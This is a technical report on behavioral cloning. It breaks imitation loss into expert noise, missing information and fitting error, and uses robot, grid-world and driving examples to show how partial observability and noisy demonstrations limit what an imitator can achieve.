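# Behavioral cloning with partial observability, noisy demonstrations and high-dimensional observations: where imitation error comes from

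## Behavioral cloning and the errors by which it is judged

Behavioral cloning trains a machine to act by copying recorded behavior. An expert, usually a person but sometimes another program, performs a task many times while a computer records the sensor readings and the expert's actions at each moment. A learning algorithm then uses these recordings to fit a policy, which is a function that takes sensor readings and outputs an action. The trained policy, called the imitator, later acts on its own.

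Behavioral cloning is a form of imitation learning, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. Some imitation learning methods try to infer the goal behind the expert's behavior, and others learn from recordings that lack the actions. Behavioral cloning ignores the goal and treats imitation as an ordinary problem of predicting the expert's next action from a given input. It is attractive in practice because showing a robot how to grasp something is often simple, while writing a reward function that would elicit the grasp can be hard, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*

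Robotics leans on the method heavily. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, describe modern large-scale robot control as mainly based on behavioral cloning and imitation learning. One such model, π0.5, turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, and robotics teams still widely fine-tune it more than a year after its release, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), the write-up of an entry to a contest in simulated housework. (Cloning no longer has that field to itself. The same entry handed 14 tasks to an agent built on the language model GPT-6 Astra, which could solve some tasks that the learned policy could not.)

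Supervised fine-tuning of language models is a version of the same procedure. The model trains on prompts paired with expert responses, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) treats as demonstrations from an expert policy. The input is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word.

### One robot, step by step

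In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) released 3,553 hours of recordings of people operating a two-armed robot by remote control. The recordings contain 134,806 episodes of 195 tasks, including folding boxes and pulling credit cards out of wallets. Each episode is a demonstration, which is a sequence of observations and expert actions.

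At each decision, the imitator observes three camera images of 224 by 224 pixels and 14 numbers that describe the robot's joints. With three color channels per pixel, this observation contains about 450,000 numbers, which is why it is called high-dimensional. The imitator outputs target positions for the joints over the next 30 steps, about one second of movement.

The state is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including quantities that no camera records. A single image does not show how fast an object is moving or what lies behind it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) add in *Physical AI* that an image may show an object's shape but leave its mass, its friction and its contact with the gripper uncertain. The human operator may know some of these things because they set up the table or have a better view. An expert that acts on information the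 imitator cannot observe is called a privileged expert.

The horizon $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. An average recording in this collection lasts about 95 seconds, so at 30 steps a second $H$ is around 2,800. The return is the total reward over the episode. For a task such as turning mugs right side up, a natural choice is 1 if every mug ends upright and 0 otherwise. Measuring the return requires running the robot, because the imitator's predictions alone don't determine it. In robot trials by Allshire and colleagues, one of their architectures completed the task of throwing bottles into a bin 73.5% of the time and the mug task 2.0% of the time.

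### The formal setting

The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the classic account in artificial intelligence. The version with a fixed horizon, close to the one that Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, use, consists of:

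- a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ and a set of observations $\mathcal{O}$;
- a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state given the current state and action;
- observation probabilities $Z(o \mid s)$ for what the agent sees in each state;
- a reward function $R(s, a)$ and a horizon $H$.

An episode begins with a random starting state $s_1$. At each step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ drawn from $Z(\cdot \mid s_t)$, picks an action $a_t$ from its policy $\pi(\cdot \mid o_t)$, and collects the reward $R(s_t, a_t)$, after which the environment moves to $s_{t+1}$. The expected return of the policy is

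$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

If every observation reveals the full state, the model reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process. Otherwise, memory is useful. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. If the robot reacts only to its latest observation, it must do the same thing in every place that looks the same, which is rarely a good plan. Therefore, $o_t$ denotes whatever the imitator receives at step $t$, either a single frame or a window of recent frames.

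The expert's policy, $\pi_E$, may depend on $o_t$ alone or, for a privileged expert, on parts of $s_t$ that $o_t$ leaves out. The expert need not be optimal, and Foster and colleagues explicitly allow an arbitrary one.

Behavioral cloning receives a list of $N$ pairs $(o_i, a_i)$, the observations and expert actions in the demonstrations, but not the states or the rewards. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) note in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that the final goal is to maximize expected return, but training maximizes the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's recorded actions.

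### Three ways to score a prediction

Behavioral cloning searches a policy class $\Pi$, for example all settings of one neural network, for the policy with the lowest average mismatch on the demonstrations:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\pi; o_i, a_i).$$

The average mismatch is the imitation loss. Most of the literature on cloning uses one of these choices for $\ell$:

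$$\ell_{\log} = -\log \pi(a_i \mid o_i), \qquad \ell_{\mathrm{sq}} = \lVert \pi(o_i) - a_i \rVert^2, \qquad \ell_{0/1} = \mathbb{1}\{\pi(o_i) \neq a_i\}.$$

Log loss penalizes the policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. Squared error measures the distance between the predicted and actual actions, which suits actions that are quantities, such as joint angles. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one, so its average is the share of wrong actions. *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots that navigate among people, describes the usual practice of using log loss for discrete actions and squared error for continuous ones. Foster and colleagues start from the wrong-action rate, the simplest version for a deterministic expert, and then show that log loss has better guarantees. Supervised fine-tuning of language models uses log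 loss, summed over the tokens of the response.

The choice of error measure matters when the expert acts differently on the same observation. Suppose operators reach around a cup from the left in 70% of demonstrations and from the right in 30%, and nothing in the images indicates which route they will take. Under log loss, the best prediction is 70% left and 30% right, with an average loss of 0.61 (in natural-log units). Under the wrong-action rate, the best prediction is always left, which is wrong 30% of the time. Under squared error, with left coded as −1 and right as +1, the best single prediction is −0.4, with an average error of 0.84. This last policy steers between the two routes, possibly into the cup, although no operator did so. In each case, the remaining loss is an error floor that more demonstrations cannot remove. The next section decomposes this floor.

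Many current robot policies train on none of these losses directly. Diffusion and flow-matching policies, which Park and Levine call the most popular approaches to date, learn to turn random noise into an action. Their training loss measures how well the network repairs a deliberately corrupted version of the expert's action, averaged over all levels of corruption. This loss and the error of the action the robot executes can move in opposite directions. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) reports experiments on a low-cost arm. For one such policy, the loss on unseen demonstrations rose during training to between 3.5 and 5.1 times its early value, while the error of the executed actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Allshire and colleagues also found that action error on unseen demonstrations tracked real-world performance, while the policies' own loss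 on the same kind of data did not do so significantly. A reported "validation loss" for a robot policy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which quantity it refers to.

### Where the error is measured

Any of these losses can be computed on different data, and the answers can disagree badly.

Training error is the imitation loss on the demonstrations that the imitator learned from. A large network can reduce it by memorizing them, unless the same input appears with conflicting actions. Cowling's results show that a low training error can be misleading. Policies trained on only 12 demonstrations fit their training data almost perfectly, better than policies trained on more data did, but had the lowest success rates. One architecture, ACT, succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts after training on 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after training on 100.

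Held-out error is the imitation loss on fresh demonstrations from the same expert. It exposes memorization, and it is the usual yardstick in machine learning. It estimates the expected loss

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(o, a) \sim \pi_E}\left[\ell(\pi; o, a)\right],$$

where the subscript means that the expert is in control and chooses which situations come up. For a program that labels photographs this would settle the matter, because its labels do not change which photographs arrive next. A robot's actions do change what it sees next.

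The remaining measurement therefore puts the imitator in control. Let it act, record the situations it reaches, and ask what the expert would have done in each:

$$L_{\text{own}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s, o) \sim \pi,\; a \sim \pi_E(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\ell(\pi; o, a)\right].$$

As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, a policy may have a low error in the situations the expert encounters and a large one in those it encounters itself. This difference in situations is called distribution shift, and a later section explains how it turns small errors into lost reward. Measuring $L_{\text{own}}$ requires an expert to label situations the policy has already visited. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this arrangement as online imitation learning, in which the learner acts and then queries the expert at every state it visited. Plain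 behavioral cloning cannot query the expert this way. A robot's success rate is often easier to obtain than $L_{\text{own}}$, but it measures return rather than agreement with the expert.

Cowling's robot arm gives an example of the gap between held-out error and task success. Cowling compared several kinds of policy for picking up a green ball and dropping it in a basket, using 25 held-out demonstrations and 930 attempts on the real robot. The kind with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, and in 96% of those attempts the arm never left its rest position. Held-out error cannot detect this failure, because the operator eventually moved in every demonstration. Part of the ranking by held-out error is an artifact, since Cowling scored the policies over different lengths of predicted movement and errors grow with length. But two other policies, scored over the same length,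 had almost equal held-out errors after 200 demonstrations (4.98 and 5.11) and success rates of 38% and 73%. Nearly all of that difference came from attempts in which the arm failed to start. The sizes of these gaps may not carry over to other robots, since this is one task on one arm, but held-out error should miss the same kind of failure wherever a policy can get stuck in a situation that the expert always leaves.

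### Two policies to compare against

Two idealized policies make it possible to say what goes wrong without blaming everything on a shortage of data. Both come from the same policy class and act on the same observations:

$$\pi_{\text{loss}} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} L(\pi), \qquad \pi_{\text{reward}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi).$$

The loss-minimizing imitator, $\pi_{\text{loss}}$, has the lowest expected imitation loss in the class. Behavioral cloning would find it with unlimited demonstrations and perfect optimization. The reward-optimal imitator, $\pi_{\text{reward}}$, earns the highest expected return when it acts in the environment.

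The expert's own policy both minimizes the expected log loss and maximizes the return if the imitator sees everything the expert acts on, the policy class contains the expert's policy, and no policy in the class has a higher return. If any of these conditions fails, the policy with the lowest expected log loss may not have the highest return.

Suppose a tool is equally likely to be in the left or the right drawer. The operator knows which, having put it there. The robot's cameras cannot see into a closed drawer, but the robot can take a moment to peer through a gap. Opening the correct drawer gives a reward of 1, opening the wrong one gives 0, and either ends the episode. Peering gives a reward of -0.1. The operator always opens the correct drawer immediately, for a return of 1. The imitator that minimizes log loss opens each drawer half the time, as in the recordings, for an expected return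 of 0.5. The reward-optimal imitator peers first and then opens the correct drawer, for a return of 0.9. However, its first action never matches the operator's, and its log loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to what the operator did. Song and colleagues list the inability to encourage information-gathering actions among the well-documented failures of learning from privileged experts.

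Imitation loss can also be a poor guide to return for reasons other than missing information. The loss gives every recorded step the same weight, and return does not. A policy that is a millimeter off throughout an episode may still pick up the cup. A policy that matches the operator exactly, except that it never closes the gripper, will fail, but it can easily have the lower average error. The expected loss also does not constrain what a policy does in situations the expert never enters. Several policies can therefore tie for the lowest loss and differ only in how they behave after a mistake, which may decide whether the task succeeds.

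The reward-optimal imitator $\pi_{\text{reward}}$ is a standard of comparison, not the target of behavioral cloning, which uses no reward. In the drawer example, tuning on the recordings could not teach the robot to peer, since no recording shows peering and the data contain no reward for the correct drawer. Where a simulator supplies rewards, researchers can approximate $\pi_{\text{reward}}$ by training a policy through trial and error on the same observations. Song and colleagues compare cloned policies with policies trained in this way. On a real robot with only recordings, the return of $\pi_{\text{reward}}$ is usually unknown.

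We still need to explain why the policy that performs best would fail to match the demonstrations, and when the mismatch matters. Some mismatch is harmless. If both routes around the cup work, a robot that always goes left disagrees with 30% of the recordings and performs just as well. But in the drawer example, a robot that matches the recordings loses 0.4 of a possible 0.9.

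## Splitting the imitation loss into its sources

The expected imitation loss splits exactly into three parts with different causes. The first comes from inconsistency in the expert's behavior, the second from information missing from the imitator's observations, and the third from the policy that training produced. Each part needs a different remedy. For example, recording more demonstrations does not reduce the loss caused by a badly placed camera.

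Let $A$ be the expert's action at a randomly chosen step of a demonstration, $O$ the imitator's observation at that step, and $S$ everything the expert acts on. If the expert watches the same camera feed as the imitator, that feed is also part of $S$. The derivation needs only the assumption that $O$ carries no further information about $A$ once $S$ is known. In other words, $O$ doesn't help predict whatever randomness remains in the expert's action, such as a slip of the hand.

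The assumption can fail if human demonstrations are strongly correlated over time, as Park and Levine hypothesize. An operator who has started around the cup on the left will probably continue on the left, and the last few frames show which side the operator took. Counting the operator's chosen route as part of $S$ fixes this.

### Log loss

The split uses three quantities from information theory, measured here in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give:

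- The entropy $H(A \mid S)$ is the average uncertainty about $A$ for someone who knows $S$. It is 0 if $S$ determines the action and 0.693 if the expert flips a fair coin.
- The mutual information $I(A; S \mid O)$ is the amount by which learning $S$ would reduce the uncertainty about $A$ for someone who already knows $O$.
- The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D(p \,\|\, q)$ is the extra log loss from predicting with $q$ when the outcomes follow $p$. As *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) notes, it is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

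Write $p(a \mid s)$ for the expert's action probabilities and $p(a \mid o)$ for how often the expert takes action $a$ when the imitator's observation is $o$. The log loss at one step is then

$$-\log \pi(A \mid O) = -\log p(A \mid S) + \log \frac{p(A \mid S)}{p(A \mid O)} + \log \frac{p(A \mid O)}{\pi(A \mid O)}.$$

This holds for any policy, since the added probabilities cancel. Now average each piece over the demonstrations. The average of $-\log p(A \mid S)$ is the entropy $H(A \mid S)$. By the assumption, $p(A \mid S)$ equals $p(A \mid S, O)$, so the log of $p(A \mid S)/p(A \mid O)$ averages to the mutual information $I(A; S \mid O)$. The log of $p(A \mid O)/\pi(A \mid O)$ averages to a KL divergence. So

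$$L_{\log}(\pi) = \underbrace{H(A \mid S)}_{\text{expert noise}} + \underbrace{I(A; S \mid O)}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(p(\cdot \mid O) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid O))\big]}_{\text{fitting error}}.$$

Only the fitting error depends on the policy. It is zero if the policy reproduces $p(a \mid o)$, which is the expert's behavior averaged over the states that could have produced the observation. Expert noise and missing information together make up the error floor, $H(A \mid O)$.

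Versions of this identity appear in several recent works. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026) derive it in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* for a robot that receives a compressed code in place of its goal, and note that the missing information remains "even with infinite data and perfect optimization". In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) give the condition under which an imitator can match its teacher exactly: given the imitator's observation, the teacher's action must not depend on anything else the teacher observes. This is weaker than requiring the imitator to see everything. An imitator with a grayscale camera can't see the color of a cup, but it can still match its teacher if color never affects the grasp.

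Information can also go missing inside the imitator. Many policies first compress their observation into a short summary $Z$ and choose the action from that. For such a policy, the fitting error splits again:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(p(\cdot \mid O) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid Z))\big] = I(A; O \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}\big[D(p(\cdot \mid Z) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid Z))\big].$$

Here $I(A; O \mid Z)$ is information that the sensors recorded but the network discarded. *Hindsight Self-Distillation* (He, Liu et al., 2026) uses this finer split for a student that acts on current camera images and learns from a teacher that also sees later frames. A better encoder might keep some of the discarded information, but a better camera would not help.

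Hyeon and colleagues measured the effect in a 4-by-4 grid, small enough for exact calculation, where an agent moves two colored cubes. Their expert picks at random among the optimal moves, so its actions are noisy but never wrong. They generated 2,000 random codes for the goal, plus a few chosen by hand. For each code, they tested the policy with the lowest log loss, which averages the expert over all the goals consistent with the code. A code that kept only the directions to the cube and the target lost almost no information about the action (0.0003). One that kept only distances lost 0.08, and one that kept only the number of remaining steps lost 0.23. Across the codes, success tracked this information loss much more closely than it tracked how well a code preserved the number of remaining steps.

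### Squared error

For actions that are quantities, the same approach works with averages in place of probabilities. Write the error as

$$A - \pi(O) = \big(A - \mathbb{E}[A \mid S]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid S] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid O]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid O] - \pi(O)\big).$$

The expert's deviation from its own average, $A - \mathbb{E}[A \mid S]$, averages to zero for every combination of $S$ and $O$. The other two brackets depend only on $S$ and $O$, so its products with them average to zero as well. Likewise $\mathbb{E}[A \mid S] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid O]$ averages to zero for every value of $O$, and $\mathbb{E}[A \mid O] - \pi(O)$ depends on $O$ alone. Squaring therefore leaves no cross terms:

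$$L_{\mathrm{sq}}(\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}(A \mid S)}_{\text{expert noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid S] \,\big|\, O\big)}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbb{E}[A \mid O] - \pi(O) \rVert^2}_{\text{fitting error}}.$$

If the action has several coordinates, their variances add up. He and colleagues apply the same argument to the training loss of a flow-matching policy, whose input includes the corrupted action as well as the observation. That loss therefore has a different floor from the error in the executed action, which is another reason not to compare the two.

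Squared error counts missing information only if that information would change the expert's average action. Suppose a driver goes straight on a clear road and swerves left or right with equal probability around an obstacle that the imitator's camera cannot see. The average steering angle is zero in both cases, so the squared-error split attributes all of the variation to expert noise and none to missing information, whereas the log-loss split counts some missing information.

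With continuous actions, log loss uses probability densities, and the entropy of a density can be negative. A log loss of −3 on joint angles is therefore neither good nor bad in itself. The terms for missing information and fitting error remain nonnegative.

### What shrinks each part

Expert noise falls only if the expert's behavior changes, for example if all operators agree to pass the cup on the left. A larger model or a better camera does not reduce it, and more demonstrations only make the estimate of it more precise.

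Whether loss counts as noise or missing information depends on what $S$ includes. In the cup example from the previous section, the floor is 0.61 nats. If each operator picks a side at random, the whole floor is noise. But if some operators always go left and the others always go right, and $S$ includes who is operating, the whole floor is missing information, and a label identifying the operator would remove it. The total is the same in both cases, and it may not be possible to tell them apart from the demonstrations alone.

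Better sensors reduce missing information, and so does memory if earlier observations contain something that the current one lacks. An additional input cannot raise the error floor, because the best policy could ignore it. It can raise the error of a policy trained on limited data, as the section on dimensionality explains.

The fitting error has two components:

$$\underbrace{\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}\big[D(p(\cdot \mid O) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid O))\big]}_{\text{class error}} + \underbrace{L(\hat{\pi}) - L(\pi_{\text{loss}})}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

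Class error arises when no policy in the class reproduces $p(a \mid o)$, and a larger or better-suited model reduces it. Estimation error comes from having too few demonstrations, or from an optimizer that stops short of the best fit. Enlarging the class to reduce class error can increase estimation error. For a deterministic expert in a finite policy class $\Pi$, Foster and colleagues prove a bound on the wrong-action rate that is proportional to $\log|\Pi|/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, so a larger class needs more demonstrations for the same guarantee.

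*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) divides the error differently. It attributes the performance gap between expert and imitator to optimization error, finite-sample error and misspecification error, and counts differences in observation as misspecification. This grouping suits the paper's purpose, since neither more data nor more computation removes misspecification error. But it puts problems that a larger network would solve in the same category as problems that only a new sensor would solve, and someone deciding what to buy needs to tell them apart.

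The robot arm in Cowling's study shows estimation error shrinking. As the number of demonstrations grew from 12 to 200, held-out action error fell for every kind of policy, with diminishing returns. At the same time, the near-perfect training fit seen with 12 demonstrations got worse. Theory predicts this pattern. A policy that fits its training data as well as its class allows has, on average, a training error below the class's lowest expected loss, while its held-out error cannot lie below that loss in expectation. As data accumulates, the two close in on the lowest loss from opposite sides, so together they give a rough idea of where it lies. (Only rough in Cowling's case, where some of the policies trained on a different loss from the action error.)

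Separating noise from missing information takes more work. In a simulator, one can train a second policy on the full state and compare its held-out log loss with that of the original policy. The difference estimates the missing information if both policies have small fitting errors. On a real robot, one could measure the noise directly by resetting the scene and having the operator repeat the same step many times, but this is slow.

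### The excess loss of the reward-optimal imitator

The split so far describes a policy that tries to predict the expert. The reward-optimal imitator, $\pi_{\text{reward}}$, does not, so it carries an additional term:

$$L(\pi_{\text{reward}}) = \text{expert noise} + \text{missing information} + \text{class error} + \underbrace{L(\pi_{\text{reward}}) - L(\pi_{\text{loss}})}_{\text{excess loss}}.$$

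The excess loss is never negative, because $\pi_{\text{reward}}$ belongs to the class in which $\pi_{\text{loss}}$ has the lowest loss. It is zero if the best way to predict the expert is also the best way to act. The two can differ when the imitator is missing information, as in the drawer example, and *IGDrivSim* (2024), a benchmark, makes the same point about self-driving cars. Expert noise can also make them differ, even if the imitator sees everything.

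A policy's loss can be above the lowest loss in its class because the policy acts better than the data (excess loss) or because it has not yet learned the data (estimation error). The loss alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

### A worked example

An object is on the left or right with equal probability, and the imitator cannot see it. The expert reaches for the correct side 90% of the time. The imitator gets a signal, "left" or "right", that is correct 80% of the time. The reward is 1 for a correct reach and 0 for a wrong one.

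Expert noise is the entropy of a 90/10 choice:

$$H(A \mid S) = -0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 = 0.325 \text{ nats}.$$

The expert's action agrees with the signal if both are correct or both are wrong, which happens with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. The floor is therefore the entropy of a 74/26 choice:

$$H(A \mid O) = -0.74 \ln 0.74 - 0.26 \ln 0.26 = 0.573 \text{ nats}.$$

The difference, 0.248 nats, is the loss from missing information. It would fall to 0.146 nats if the signal were correct 90% of the time, and to zero if the signal were perfect. The loss from noise would be 0.325 nats in all three cases.

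The loss-minimizing imitator puts probability 0.74 on the side the signal indicates. If it samples its action from these probabilities, it succeeds with probability $0.8 \times 0.74 + 0.2 \times 0.26 = 0.644$. A policy that always follows the signal succeeds 80% of the time, which is the best possible with this information. It disagrees with the expert on 26% of actions, and its log loss is infinite, like that of the robot that looks into the drawer. If it instead puts probability 0.99 on the indicated side, its log loss is about 1.20 nats, of which 0.63 is excess loss.

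With a perfect signal, the imitator sees what the expert sees, so only noise contributes to the floor. The loss-minimizing imitator now copies the expert's mistakes and, like the expert, succeeds 90% of the time. The reward-optimal imitator succeeds 100% of the time and disagrees with the expert on exactly the 10% of actions that the expert gets wrong.

| Signal | Policy | Log loss (nats) | Disagrees with expert | Correct side |
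|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct 80% of the time | samples from $p(a \mid o)$ | 0.573 | 38.5% | 64.4% |
| correct 80% of the time | always follows the signal | infinite | 26% | 80% |
| always correct | samples from $p(a \mid o)$ | 0.325 | 18% | 90% |
| always correct | always follows the signal | infinite | 10% | 100% |

A high log loss is a poor guide here to how well a policy acts. With the 80% signal, the policy that puts probability 0.99 on the indicated side has a log loss of 1.20 and succeeds 79% of the time. A policy that puts only 0.21 on the indicated side, and so usually picks the other side, has about the same log loss but succeeds 33% of the time.

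### What changes with the loss

In the table, the sampling policy has the lower log loss under either signal, but the policy that follows the signal has the lower wrong-action rate. No policy has a lower rate than that, so its excess loss by this measure is zero. The floor also splits differently when measured by wrong-action rate. With the 80% signal, even a predictor that knew the hidden side would be wrong about the expert 10% of the time, and missing information adds another 16 percentage points.

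Under squared error, with left and right again coded as −1 and +1, expert noise contributes 0.36 and missing information contributes 0.41, for a floor of 0.77. The policy that reaches this floor outputs 0.48 when the signal is "right", which is again a compromise between the two sides. Always following the signal gives a squared error of 1.04.

The sampling policy does worst by this measure, at 1.54, exactly twice the floor. The factor of two holds whenever a policy draws its actions from the same distribution as the expert's, independently of the expert's draw, because both draws vary and the expected squared difference is twice the variance. Comparisons of action error therefore favor a policy that outputs an average over one that samples, even if the sampling policy has learned the expert's behavior perfectly. Action error is also an incomplete guide when all the policies sample. In simulations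 by Park and Levine, success kept rising after the squared error had leveled off.

### Sampling or taking the most likely action

In the left-or-right example, the reward-optimal policy needs no extra training, because it is the loss-minimizing imitator taking the most likely action instead of sampling. Sampling at a temperature $T$ below 1 falls between these two rules. It raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, which favors the likelier actions. With the 80% signal, a temperature of 0.5 raises success from 64.4% to 73.4%, but worsens the policy's log loss from 0.573 to 0.660.

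Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, show when this lets an imitator surpass its experts. They assume unlimited data from several experts who face the same inputs. The policy with the lowest log loss is then the experts' average, and if it samples its actions, it never gets more reward than the best expert. At a low temperature, it approximates a majority vote, which removes errors that the experts make at random. Their proof for a single noisy expert covers the perfect-signal case above. They also trained one model on transcripts of online chess games by players rated at most 1000, and another on games by players rated at most 1300. Both models reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature near zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which Zhang and colleagues connect to less diversity in its data.

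Majority voting helps only with errors that cancel out. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states the condition that expert errors must be uncorrelated. If experts misjudge some kind of object 60% of the time, always in the same way, a policy that takes the most likely action misjudges it every time.

The rule also fails when some mistakes are worse than others. If, in the example with the 80% signal, reaching right when the object is on the left knocks over a glass and earns a reward of −5, then following the signal earns 0.3 on average, while always reaching left earns 0.5. The reward-optimal imitator therefore ignores the signal and disagrees with the expert half the time, so it has excess loss even when loss is measured by the wrong-action rate.

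In tasks with many steps, always taking the most likely action can produce behavior that no expert showed. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, cloned human pilots in LunarLander, a simulated landing task with four actions, using only episodes in which the pilots scored at least 200. The cloned policy averaged +185.6 when it sampled its actions and −190.2 when the same network took the most likely action each time. The pilots controlled thrust by varying how often they fired the engines. If a pilot fires an engine in, say, 30% of frames and does nothing in the rest, firing is never the most likely action, so a policy that always picks that action lets the craft fall. The entropy $H(A \mid S)$ includes this variation as expert noise, even though the pilots used it to control the craft.

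## Partial observability: experts that see more than the imitator

The other part of the error floor, missing information, comes from aliasing. Two states are aliased if they give the imitator the same observation. Aliasing is harmless if the expert acts the same way in both states, but otherwise cloning learns the average of the expert's actions.

*Racing the Clock* (Meher, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that must find as many objects of one kind, such as chairs, as it can in an unfamiliar house. An expert that receives the location of every chair may turn left in one house and right in another, even if the robot's first camera view is the same in both. From these demonstrations, the robot can learn only how often the expert turns each way.

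### The lowest achievable loss

Suppose state $s_1$ accounts for a share $w$ of the steps at which the imitator observes $o$, and state $s_2$ accounts for the rest. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the expert's action probabilities in the two states. The best prediction is the mixture $m = w p_1 + (1-w) p_2$, and the missing information at this observation is

$$w\, D(p_1 \,\|\, m) + (1-w)\, D(p_2 \,\|\, m).$$

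This is zero only if $p_1 = p_2$. The minimum loss is therefore positive whenever the imitator sometimes encounters aliased states in which the expert acts differently, as Mammadov and colleagues conclude.

An imitator can fail often even when the loss floor is small. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, one of which is an aliased choice between left and right, and the imitator predicts the other 99 perfectly. The aliased step contributes a loss of 0.693 nats, so the average loss per step is only 0.007, but the imitator goes the wrong way in half of episodes.

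Corners, a test environment from the same paper, shows the effect almost in isolation. An agent starts at the center of a 9-by-9 grid and must reach one of the four corners. Only the privileged expert, often called the teacher in this literature, observes which corner is correct. The cloned imitator, or student, succeeded in 24% of episodes, about what it would get by walking to a random corner. Yet the student's observations are enough to solve the task, because visiting all four corners takes at most 28 moves and the limit is 60. A student trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) succeeded every time.

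### Information the expert has no use for

The demonstrations never include the search through the corners, because the teacher already has the information the search would provide. As with the closed drawers, the imitator has no example of looking to copy.

TunnelVision, another environment from Mammadov and colleagues, penalizes the agent for using steps to look around. The agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid with randomly placed obstacles. At each step it can move in any of the four compass directions, whichever way it is facing, or turn to face one of them. The teacher observes all the cells around the agent, while the student observes only the three in front. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, hitting an obstacle gives −1 and ends the episode, and any step that brings the agent no closer to the goal gives −0.01.

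Suppose the agent faces north and the goal is to the southeast. The teacher moves east if the eastern cell is free and south if it isn't. The student can see neither cell, so the two cases look the same to it. If it copies the teacher's mix of moves, it will sometimes walk into an obstacle. It would do better to turn east, look, and then move. A turn lowers the reward by 0.01, and the difference in reward between reaching the goal and crashing is 2, so turning is worthwhile if it prevents a crash more than about one time in 200. The teacher already sees both cells, so turning would only lower its reward.

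Cloning succeeded in 12% of episodes. DAgger, an interactive method in which the teacher labels the situations the student reaches, succeeded in 15%. DAgger supplies more labels, but they come from a teacher that still does not need to turn. Reinforcement learning on the student's own observations succeeded in every episode. The input's dimension does not contribute to this failure, since teacher and student both receive 16 numbers, although some of them are constant for the student.

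Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability*, define the optimality gap as the difference in return between the best policy that acts on the student's observations and the policy that best imitates the expert. In this report's notation, the gap is $J(\pi_{\text{reward}}) - J(\pi_{\text{loss}})$, if the policy class is large enough to contain both policies. The gap is large in TunnelVision, but it can be zero even when the student performs far worse than the expert, as the next example shows.

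### When can an imitator with other inputs match the expert?

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, consider an imitator that learns to drive from drone footage of a highway. The footage records the positions and speeds of cars, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver uses. In a simplified version with binary variables, the right action depends on the tail light, which is on half the time regardless of what the drone records. The driver always acts correctly and gets a reward of 1. The cloned policy matches the driver's action frequencies perfectly but gets an average reward of 0.5. No policy could do better with the drone's data, because both actions are equally likely to be right given that data. The cloned policy's optimality gap is therefore zero, and only a better sensor could raise its reward.

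The paper gives a criterion for when an imitator can match the expert's reward. Draw an arrow from every variable to the variables it directly affects, and then delete the arrows that leave the action. The expert's reward can be matched if and only if some set $Z$ of the imitator's inputs now makes the action and the reward independent. In that case, a policy that samples from the expert's action frequencies given $Z$ earns the same distribution of rewards as the expert. If there is no such set, then no policy worked out from the demonstrations will match the expert in every environment with that diagram. (It may still do so in some of them.)

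The tail light fails the test because it affects both the driver's action and the reward. By contrast, an operator might reach around a cup on the left when the radio is on and on the right when it is off, with both routes working equally well. If the radio is on half the time and the imitator doesn't observe whether it is on, the log-loss floor is 0.693 nats. The radio has no other effect on the reward, so the cloned policy succeeds as often as the operator. Missing information always raises the log-loss floor, but it lowers return only if it concerns something that affects the outcome.

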